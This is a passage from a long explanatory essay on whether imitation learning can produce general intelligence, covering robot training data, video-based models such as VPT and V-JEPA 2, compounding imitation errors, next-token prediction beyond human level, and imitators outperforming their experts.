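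Goldberg considers two shortcuts, simulation and online video, and finds both inadequate. Simulators can produce training data easily, and they work well for robots that fly or walk. Handling objects is much harder to simulate because it depends on slight deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future.

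His 100,000 years assumes a constant rate of collection, but collection has already sped up. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in less than a year, or over 11 years' worth. If all of it were suitable, that pace would cut the wait to under 9,000 years. If the pace also doubled every year, the wait would be about 13 years. Doubling may be hard to sustain because people have to be paid to steer robot arms, whereas they write web pages for their own reasons.

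| Data | Years |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a vision-language model (time to read or view) | 100,000 |
| Video on YouTube | 35,000 |
| Video used to train V-JEPA 2 | over 114 |
| Package sorting by Ambi Robotics' machines | 22 |
| Robotics data Scale AI collected in less than a year | over 11 |
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's count | 1 |

Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is less than two years of continuous recording, yet can already drink from a cup and pull on a sock. Evolution gives children a head start, so a robot may need far more data, but the child's example suggests that the task itself doesn't require 100,000 years of practice. There is also no reason to expect an hour of reading and an hour of arm movements to teach the same amount.

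Robot data needs variety as well as quantity. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered its 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and more sorting data would not teach them to fold a towel. Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering so that robots become useful soon, then collecting data as they work and moving on to related tasks. He agrees that learned models will eventually be the better approach and disagrees only about when. The Robot Report contrasts him with Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who think humanoid robots could perform surgery or work as butlers within a few years.

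The most serious objection to the estimate is that robots might learn most of what they need from other sources. That depends on whether video is useful without the commands. Researchers have tried two main ways of using such video.

### Inferring the missing actions

One way is to infer the commands from the video. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022) did this for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. People had posted huge amounts of Minecraft video online, but without the keypresses and mouse movements.

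The team first recorded 1,962 hours of hired players, including every keypress and mouse movement. They used these recordings to train a labeller, which estimates the action at each moment from the whole clip:

$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

Here *a_t* is the action at time *t* and *o_1* to *o_T* are all the frames. A player must choose *a_t* from only the frames up to *o_t*. The labeller is also given the later frames, which makes inferring the action much easier. On recordings outside its training data, the labeller got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

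Next, the team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered it down to 70,000 hours of suitable play. The labeller filled in the actions. A model with half a billion weights then learned, by ordinary behaviour cloning, to predict those actions from the current and earlier frames.

The resulting imitator could chop down trees, cut planks and build a crafting table, a sequence that takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. But it built 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. After further training to imitate people building simple houses, it built 213 times as many tables and began to make stone tools.

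Baker and colleagues then used RL to train a smaller version to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. When RL started from an imitator that had also trained on early-game videos, the resulting model succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 12% for people given the same goal. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, compared with 57% for people. RL without the imitation stage achieved almost nothing. Collecting one log by hand takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and a player who attacked at random half the time would manage that about once in 10¹⁸ tries. These results are good evidence for a version of the base claim with video in place of text, because the imitator played poorly but gave RL something to improve.

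Imitators were about as good when the labeller was trained on 100 hours of recordings as when it was trained on the full set. The team estimated that the necessary labelled recordings would cost only about $2,000. If robots could learn this way, Goldberg's gap would be much smaller.

But Minecraft is an unusually favourable case. The people in the videos and the imitator both act through a keyboard and mouse, and most actions soon change the picture. In a kitchen, much depends on pressure, which the camera can't see. A two-fingered gripper also can't move exactly as a human hand does, so even perfect labels for the cook's movements would need translating into the robot's.

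### Predicting what happens next

In the other approach, the model first learns from video how scenes change, without trying to recover anyone's commands. It then learns from a small amount of robot data how its own actions change a scene. Yann LeCun has championed a version of this called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun co-authored while at Meta, learns in two stages. In the first, a network called an encoder turns a video into lists of numbers that represent its contents. Training hides parts of the video, and a second network, the predictor, has to supply the numbers for the hidden parts:

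$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(m, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the video with parts missing, *y* is the whole video, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor and *m* marks where the missing parts are. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The loss is computed only on the missing parts.

If the encoder turned every video into the same numbers, its outputs would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, the prediction targets come from *Ē*, a slowly changing copy of the encoder that the loss doesn't adjust directly.

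The model predicts these numbers instead of pixels, so it doesn't have to predict the exact position of every leaf on a tree and can keep what is predictable, such as the path of a thrown ball. A small added network used the numbers to predict what people in kitchen videos would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

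In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of Droid recordings. It predicts the next scene from the current scene and a possible arm movement. The team gave it no rewards, task descriptions or indication of which recordings showed successes. The predictor can learn what a movement does from a failed grasp, even though nobody would want a robot to imitate that grasp.

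The robot needs a picture of the goal to act. It tries out 800 possible movements in the predictor, then samples new ones around those whose predicted results are closest to the picture. After ten rounds it makes one movement, looks at the scene and starts again. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds.

The team tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, which learns by behaviour cloning. Octo had already been trained on more than a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on all of Droid. Each figure in the table is the average of two sets of ten trials.

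| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but the table doesn't isolate the value of video because the two systems differ in method as well as training data. A comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video, suggests that a large quantity of video isn't enough. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours, but after further training on Droid it never picked up and placed either object. It needed four minutes to plan each movement, even with a tenth as many candidates, so its slowness may explain part of the difference.

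People also did some of the hardest planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. For each pick-and-place trial, they supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

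Later work has improved the first stage. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) aimed for more detailed representations of each part of a scene. Their loss covers the visible parts of the video as well as the hidden ones, and applies at several depths of the network (TechTalks, *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward*, 2026). In a newer project, whose researchers include LeCun, a model adjusts while it plans if, say, an object turns out lighter than expected (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026).

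### Why small errors grow

V-JEPA 2-AC makes a new plan from what its camera shows after every movement. A robot that only imitates has no plan to correct, so it can drift off course, as can a language model or a car trained to copy human drivers. In theory, this problem is worse for systems that control a physical body.

Suppose a task has *T* steps, and that in situations the expert would visit, the learner picks a wrong action with probability *ε*. Count each wrong step as a cost of 1. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the learner so far off course that every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1, and the expected total is at most

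$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

With *ε* at 0.001, the expected number of wrong steps is up to 0.47 for a 30-step task and up to 1.83 for a 60-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the maximum. If the learner could always recover immediately, the expected numbers would be 0.03 and 0.06.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit the *T*²*ε* bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. Their remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and add the answers to the training data. The bound then grows in proportion to *T*, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. This works well when an expert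 is available, but a system learning from a recorded cooking video can't ask the cook what to do about a dropped egg.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that plain imitation can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth without asking for help. A simplified version of the argument supposes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner is choosing among |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Take a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction *p* of complete runs. The chance that *n* demonstrations all fail to expose it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once *n* is well above log|Π|/*p*, probably no such candidate is left. The survivors therefore depart from the expert in at most about log|Π|/*n* of runs, however long the runs are. If the total reward for a run can vary by at most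 *R*, the learner's expected shortfall is at most roughly

$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

The shortfall does not depend on the length of the task, *T*, but only if the candidate policies include the expert's, the same policy applies at every step, and the total reward, *R*, does not grow with *T*. If every step earns its own reward, *R* grows with *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

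The argument also requires the model to match the expert exactly. A language model can choose the same token a writer chose, but a robot that has to turn its wrist by 3.172 degrees will always be slightly off. Every realistic candidate therefore departs from the expert at the first step, and the calculation is no longer useful.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with *T*. This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. The result applies to imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve no complicated randomness. As an illustration of exponential growth, an error of 1 millimetre that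 grows by 10% at each step reaches nearly 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

Their proof uses two systems that need opposite corrections but look alike in the demonstrations, so the learner can't tell which one it is in. Both systems are stable, so it could stay safe by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating the expert. If it does imitate the expert, its corrections will make its errors worse in one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy they tested.

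Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this problem that roboticists were already using. One is to have the model choose several actions at a time, called an action chunk, and carry them out before its next observation. Another is to generate actions with diffusion, which can represent several distinct options. A third is to collect demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) later proved that, in stable systems, fairly short chunks are enough to stop the error from growing with the length of the task.

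These are worst-case results. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* included experiments with a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the walk. But preventing that growth isn't enough to make a robot competent. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on inexpensive real robots. One of them, ACT, the imitation method that popularised action chunks, succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones.

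Demonstrations also rarely include recovery from mistakes. In robot trials reported in *VLA-JEPA* (2026), two widely used models, π0 and π0.5, didn't try again after missing an object. *VLA-JEPA* attributes this to their training data, which contained no examples of reopening the gripper and grasping again. A model also trained on videos of people did try again, because people in videos often need a second attempt. Video evidently includes some of the failed attempts that finished text leaves out. The model was still no better than π0.5 at picking up a banana, with both succeeding about 50% of the time.

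### Robots that start from a language model

Most of the leading robot models now start from a network trained on text and images from the web. Developers then train it to turn a camera picture and an instruction into robot commands, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). If the model gets its knowledge from text and images, it may only need robot data to learn how to move.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares a vision-language-action model that had general training on robot data with one that started directly from a Qwen vision-language model. On short, familiar tasks with one arm, the robot-trained model succeeded 92.5% of the time and the Qwen-based model 77.5%. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as clearing a toy chicken and a pepper off a table, they scored 82.5% and 47.5%, with partial credit for completed steps. These figures are rough because each task had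 only ten runs. They suggest that a model can do fairly well on simple tasks starting from web data, but that broad robot experience matters more when the task is long and the objects are new, even though web data should help a model recognize objects such as a pepper.

Language seems to help more when the movements are simple. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) followed written directions through unfamiliar simulated buildings and reached the right place 57.5% of the time on one benchmark and 59.6% on another. That is far from reliable, but the main difficulty in this task is matching words to places.

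Individual tasks show how large the gap between knowing and doing is. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on benchmark tasks. On tasks from its training, the model took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar 87% of the time. It never fit an object onto a square peg, placed cups or put a shape into a shape sorter, although none of these is hard to understand. On tasks it hadn't trained on, its average success rate was 24%. It sometimes closed a microwave or turned off a light, but it failed at other tasks, such as closing a laptop.

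Pre-training a robot on a wider variety of tasks can help it learn new ones, even when it barely improves performance on familiar ones. *JEPA-ICL* (2026), a robot model that can take a video of a person doing the task as its instruction, succeeded on 80.0% of attempts at familiar tasks after pre-training on 15 tasks, and on 81.0% after pre-training on 45. With ten robot demonstrations of each new task, its success rate on those tasks rose from 79.0% to 85.5% as the number of pre-training tasks increased. Including the human video raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 8 percentage points compared with the same model without it.

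How capable these robots look depends heavily on the test. *JEPA-ICL* averaged 97.6% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which several systems now score above 95%. On a harder benchmark in *OpenWAM* (2026), StarVLA-α averaged 3.2% and DM0.5 averaged 19.3%. DM0.5 succeeded on 18% of one group of tasks in their standard form but only 4% in the randomised form. A robot in a stranger's kitchen faces conditions closer to the randomised form. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports that, in open-world simulations, leading VLAs make many mistakes that aren't reflected in the usual scores.

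Developers' accounts are more optimistic. In *π0.7* (2026), the robotics company Physical Intelligence reports "first signs" of its models recombining skills from different tasks. The model could use new kitchen appliances, and it enabled a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. If this holds up, it directly answers Goldberg, because recombination would let a modest number of demonstrations cover many more tasks. These are a company's claims about its own product, though, and it claims only first signs. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other developers, with tools for uploading their own data and fine-tuning, which suggests that some customers still need data of their own.

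### Should a model begin with video?

LeCun thinks starting from text is a mistake. He expects language models to become more useful, particularly for writing code, but told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). His byte comparison was one argument for this view. He also argues that the physical world is full of detail nobody can predict, so a system should learn to represent what is predictable and then plan by imagining the results of its actions. Adding a video generator to a language model wouldn't satisfy him. In a September 2026 talk covered by Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he dismissed predicting pixels as the wrong problem.

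V-JEPA 2-AC is the best evidence for this view so far. It learned from far less robot data than Octo and planned better than a video generator. LeCun's company, AMI, has not yet added much evidence. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product or research results, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said AMI was starting with fundamental research and wasn't the kind of startup that has revenue within six months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

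The best reply is that a system that starts with text can take in video later. Some of the evidence comes from LeCun's own work. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained without any language, to a language model, and the combination achieved the best scores for its size on several video question-answering tests. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model (VLA) and raised its success rate by 7.4 percentage points on LIBERO and 6.7 on a harder version. On a real robot, the combined model outperformed the original while using a fifth as many demonstrations. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that VLAs become able to learn from videos of people as the models get larger.

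LeCun could fairly answer that the video in these systems provides what text couldn't. That is a good argument against the idea that text is enough for a robot, but that idea has little support. To show that text is the wrong place to start, he would need a system built on video that outperforms one built on text and then given the same video, and none of these experiments compares the two.

Language may also fill a gap in V-JEPA 2-AC, which takes its goals as pictures. To have the robot put a cup on a shelf, someone has to show it pictures of the cup already there and of the stages in between. Assran and colleagues suggest stating goals in words as a next step. A language model could plausibly also break the job into stages, since written instructions contain many examples of this, while the video model works out how to move the arm.

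## Does the training objective stop rewarding ability at the human level?

Some object that an imitator can't become better than the people it imitates, even if video and robot recordings widen the range of what it can imitate. Training rewards the model for writing what people wrote, so on this view it stops rewarding improvement once the model writes as well as they did. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes this objection coming up in small talk at a housewarming party. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out a mathematical version before arguing against it. In that version, no model can have a lower expected loss than one that exactly matches the process that produced the text.

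That much is true. But it doesn't follow that matching the process takes only as much ability as the process has.

### A list of primes

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with an example in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, such as "8051, 83, 97". Whoever made the page only had to multiply 83 by 97. A model that reads the line from left to right gets 8051 first, so it has to factorise that number to predict the primes.

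The difference hardly matters for small primes, but it is large for 300-digit ones. A laptop can multiply two of them in a fraction of a second, yet no publicly known method could factorise the product on any existing computer in a useful time. There are about 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length, so a model that can only guess incurs nearly 1,000 bits of loss on the first prime, while a model that could factorise would incur almost none. Either model can find the second prime by division, so it adds little loss. The loss therefore still rewards factorising ability far beyond that of the person who wrote the line.

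If the page listed the primes first, the model would only have to multiply. In standard information theory the order makes no difference to the total:

$$H(X) + H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) + H(X \mid Y)$$

Here *H(X)* is the average number of bits needed to predict *X*, and *H(Y | X)* is the average number needed to predict *Y* once *X* is known. The equation assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues tested what happens when computing power is limited, using rows of cells that are each on or off. They applied a fixed rule eight times, each time updating every cell according to its own state and its two neighbours'. A language model learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as theory allows, but it never predicted the starting row from the final row that well.

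Lists of primes are rare, but plenty of ordinary text is also easier to write than to predict. Researchers who run a drug trial can write "patients on the drug recovered no faster" without having expected it, because they have seen the results. If a model gives the actual result a probability of 60%, its loss is 0.74 bits, and at 90% the loss falls to 0.15 bits. Better medical knowledge therefore keeps lowering the loss even after the model can predict the result as well as the researchers could before the trial.

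*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a similar example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. One doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model needs something like a theory of the disease. Predicting fiction can also require inferences that the writer didn't have to make. Finzi and colleagues take the example of a murder mystery from Sutskever. The author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, but the model has to work out the name from the clues.

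None of this makes everything predictable. If a trial's result came down to chance, even a perfect predictor would pay for it.

### From reward to ability

There are three separate questions: whether the loss still rewards improvement beyond human ability, whether a real network trained on finite data gets there, and whether it would show the ability when asked to continue human text. The primes example settles only the first question. Yudkowsky himself says a GPT, the kind of language model he has in mind, obviously won't succeed with large primes.

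One obstacle is that a network can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. Yudkowsky puts the limit at about 200 sequential steps for GPT-4. If no setting of the weights can factorise a 600-digit number in that many steps, training can't find one, however strongly the loss would reward it. The same limit applies in a milder form to any text that took its author hours to write.

The reward may also be too small to matter. Suppose a line with two 300-digit primes appeared once in every billion tokens. Learning to factorise would lower the average loss by about a millionth of a bit per token, out of very roughly 4 bits per token for English as a whole. Getting "he" and "she" right, which Gwern already thought was a worryingly weak signal, lowers the loss by up to 80,000 times as much. A network with limited capacity will reduce its loss more by learning pronouns and many other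 things before it uses any weights for factorising.

Factorising is also hard to learn through the small improvements that training makes, because most of a factorising method is no use without the rest. The bat disease is more promising because a model can learn about it in steps, each of which makes the next case history easier to predict. It can start by noticing that coughs and fevers go together, then that bat farmers have more of both, then that the fever comes about four days later.

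Finzi and colleagues ran experiments that resemble both situations. In one, they again used rows of cells, with 32 cells and four updates, but hid some cells of the starting row and had the model predict the final row. With *h* cells hidden, there are 2^*h* possible starting rows. The model could still reach the best possible loss, and its progress looked like that of a model trying every candidate and discarding those that didn't fit. The program that made the data did no such search, because it had the whole starting row. But the computing power the model needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. If it doubled with each hidden cell, going from 5 hidden cells to 25 would take about a million times as much.

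In the easier experiment, a program wrote sequences of eight symbols using a table of how likely each symbol was to follow the previous one. The model received the table with some entries missing, then the sequence. It learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Again, the program that wrote the sequences never had to estimate anything.

So real networks can learn from prediction alone to do things that the source of their data never did. These were small models trained on a single task, though, and on web text, learning the same skill would compete with learning everything else people write about. From this evidence, I would guess that prediction is most likely to take a model beyond the abilities of the people who wrote its training text where examples are common, each improvement in skill makes predictions a bit better, and no single token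 needs much calculation. Recognising patterns across millions of case histories meets these conditions, but proving a hard theorem in one go doesn't.

### What a minimum says about a real system

Yudkowsky also made the bolder claim that the task of a GPT is mathematically "harder than being an actual human". One commenter on his essay agreed that predicting text doesn't cap out at human intelligence but rejected this argument for it, because the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will achieve. We can't judge how clever people are from the difficulty of a task they attempt, such as predicting winning lottery numbers. Another commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a trained player that wins a third of its games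 hasn't learned to do that, so there is little point in calling its task hard.

The long reply also points out that being human is a task with no upper limit. If brains also learn by prediction, which Astral Codex Ten calls a close but not exact analogue of a language model's task, a perfect brain would have to predict everything a person might ever see, including the results of particle collisions if that person is a physicist at a collider. No human brain comes close. If an unlimited task doesn't make people's abilities unlimited, it needn't make language models' abilities unlimited either. The reply suggests comparing what the two systems are built from and what resources they have.

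Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve a GPT's task. He was arguing against the view that nothing would push a model imitating human text to learn abilities that people lack, and his critic agreed that this view is wrong. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* still complained that the essay states a bolder claim than the modest one it argues for. That seems fair, since the title, for instance, is about what GPTs are, while the primes example only shows what their training requires.

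The same reviewer thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. That is a good reason not to use the answer to forecast the abilities of current products. But the question still matters for the claim that imitating human-written text is enough on its own to produce general intelligence. That claim would be seriously weakened if the objective stopped rewarding improvement at the human level.

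### How good are people at predicting text?

The argument so far assumes that models can surpass the human level at next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured that level and found that small models had already surpassed it.

In the first experiment, 60 people played a game on a website where they read a passage from a collection of web pages and guessed the most likely next token. After each guess, they saw the correct token and guessed the one after it. Across 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same collection, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven players who made more than 500 guesses all scored between 26% and 32%.

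Some of the gap may arise because tokens are often odd fragments of words. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. But this filter also often removed rare names, which models predict better than people do, so they couldn't tell how much of the narrowing came from removing fragments and how much from removing names.

Models train to give probabilities, not single guesses. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment estimated people's from comparisons:

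$$h(y) = \left( \sum_{x} \frac{h(x)}{h(y)} \right)^{-1}$$

Here *h(y)* is the probability a person gives to the true token *y*, and the sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary, including *y*. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, the true one was "freezer", and a player thought "bowl" half as likely and "oven" a tenth as likely. The player's probability for "freezer" would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.63. In practice, the researchers compared the true token with a few plausible alternatives generated by GPT-2-small and corrected for how they had picked them.

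Fifty-four people made 1,640 of these comparisons, and their estimated loss was worse than that of GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million weights. This result is rougher than the first because it covers only 120 true tokens, players had to choose from eleven fixed percentages, and some found the scoring confusing. It also partly reflects that people are bad at stating probabilities.

Even so, it casts doubt on the figure of 0.7 bits per character that Gwern's essay gave for people. At four characters per token, that would be 2.8 bits per token, far better than these players managed. Shlegeris and colleagues traced another widely quoted human score to a study that extrapolated it from people's ratings of whether sentences looked human. If people were never that good at predicting text, matching a person's loss can't be the sign that a model has reached human intelligence, because small models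 had done so by 2022 and still couldn't write a coherent essay.

Writing requires only one good continuation, but predicting text requires assigning the right probability to every possible continuation. Prediction therefore rewards knowing thousands of surnames, which spellings a newspaper prefers, and how often sports reports mention the weather, none of which makes anyone a better thinker. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise notes that models may have beaten people at prediction because of their broader general knowledge, and that they could do so and still be poor at planning.

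A model can also predict text better than a person on average while doing worse on the tokens that require reasoning. Suppose it beats the person by half a bit on 99 tokens out of 100 but does worse by 5 bits on the last, which is the conclusion of an argument. The model is still ahead by about 0.45 bits per token, even though it can't follow the argument.

### Knowing the answer and writing the mistake

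Even a model that had become more able than the people whose text it learned from wouldn't necessarily write better than they do. Suppose nine in ten pupils are careful with sums, getting 98% right and forgetting to carry in 1%. The tenth gets only 8% right and forgets to carry in 90%. Given "47 + 38 =" on a fresh page of homework, an ideal predictor assigns a probability of 89% to the right answer, 85.

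Now suppose the page already contains one sum with a forgotten carry. That makes it about 91% likely that the careless pupil is writing. The predictor gives 82% probability to 75, the answer without the carry, and only 16% to 85. It can still add as well as before, and the same weights would produce 85 on another page. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the wrong answer more frequent, because it is the most likely one.

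Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress playing someone she knows well. She can guess and perform that person's mistakes without being equally prone to mistakes herself. His critic replied that the comparison fits some errors better than others. Random slips are unpredictable, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to follow the process that produces it. A model that gets 75 by adding without carrying may never compute the correct answer, 85, while predicting that text. In that case, the ability is still in the model's weights, but the model isn't using it.

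Language models sometimes reproduce programmers' mistakes exactly. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs from real Java projects, gave seven models the code before each faulty line, and had them write the next line. On average, a model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original programmer's mistake. For GPT-4o, that share was 83%. In one case, a programmer comparing two shapes had fetched the first shape's outline twice, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

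This shows that models reproduce human errors, but not that they could have written the correct code. Guo and colleagues took the code from public projects, so the models may have memorised the faulty versions. To find out whether the models had an ability they didn't show, one would also have to ask them to find the bugs and count how often they succeeded on lines they had just got wrong.

A different context can sometimes bring out a model's hidden ability. For example, the heading "Answer key" makes 85 the likely continuation again. This works because people do write correct sums, and it gets harder when nobody has written the right answer. If a model understood the bat disease better than the doctors, it would predict the fever when completing a case history, because the doctor was recording what happened to the patient. But it would still give the doctor's mistaken explanation when continuing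 a letter about the disease, because that is what the doctor would have written.

Asking the model to reason aloud doesn't fully solve this problem. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that a model can predict how a news story ends directly, or it can predict a person thinking through how it might end. The direct prediction can draw on patterns in the news that no person has noticed, but the model has to make it within a few tokens. Reasoning aloud lets the model do far more computation, but a pure imitator will use it on the steps a person would have taken.

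## Can an imitator outperform the people it imitates?

A model that continues one person's text will reproduce that person's mistakes. But models learn from many people, who make different mistakes, and this sometimes lets a model do better than everyone it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is named for this effect and proves some results about when it can happen.

Their definition starts with *k* experts, *f_1* to *f_k*. An expert is anyone whose answers are in the training data, however bad the answers are. Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 for the best move in a chess position and 0 for any other, and *R(f)* is the average reward that *f* earns on a test. A model *f̂* that learned by imitating the experts transcends them if

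$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model therefore has to beat the best expert, not just the average one.

Faithful imitation can't achieve this if every expert is equally likely to have answered every input. Because a perfect imitator averages over its sources, its answers are what we would get by picking an expert at random each time and letting that expert answer. In the long run it earns the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it:

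$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three players find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, their imitator finds it 50% of the time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates despite this result. In skill denoising, the model favours its most likely answers instead of sampling faithfully, which removes some of the experts' errors. Skill selection works when experts write mostly about what they know, so that they are not all equally likely to have answered a given question. In skill generalization, the model combines what different experts knew to answer questions that none of them could.

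### Cancelling out mistakes

Suppose three chess players face a position with one best move. Each plays it with probability 0.4 and otherwise makes a blunder, a different one for each player. A perfect imitator of the group gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. If it samples from those probabilities, it does no better than the players, but if it always takes the likeliest move, it is right every time. Lowering the sampling temperature improves its play gradually, so it finds the best move 57% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 91% at 0.2.

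Now suppose all three players favour the same blunder. The imitator gives that blunder a probability of 0.6, so if it always picks the most likely move, it will blunder every time.

The wisdom-of-crowds effect, in which different people's mistakes cancel out, was known long before machine learning. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the middle one of 787 guesses in a competition to guess an ox's weight was within 1% of the correct figure. The Marquis de Condorcet had worked out the mathematics for voting in 1785. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. In the chess example 40% was enough, because a position offers many possible moves and the best one only needed more votes than any single blunder.

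An imitator can outperform even a single expert if the expert's mistakes are random. For example, a player might pick at random from 30 legal moves nine times in ten and find the best move the rest of the time. The best move then has a probability of 0.13 and every other move has 0.03, so an imitator that always takes the most likely move plays perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any expert who mixes right answers with uniformly random ones. People's mistakes are rarely so random, and a low temperature won't correct habitual ones, such as the careless pupil's forgetting to carry.

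### Chess programs that beat their teachers

Chess is a convenient place to look for transcendence because players have ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, then, counting a draw as half a win, the stronger player should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

or about 76% for a gap of 200 points.

The chess program Maia was an early, accidental example. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues designed it to play like people at a chosen skill level, rather than to win, and presented it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). The team's announcement on the free chess website Lichess, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, describes nine versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900, trained on over 100 million games played on the site. Maia predicted up to 53% of people's moves, while Stockfish, one of the strongest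 chess engines, matched about 38%.

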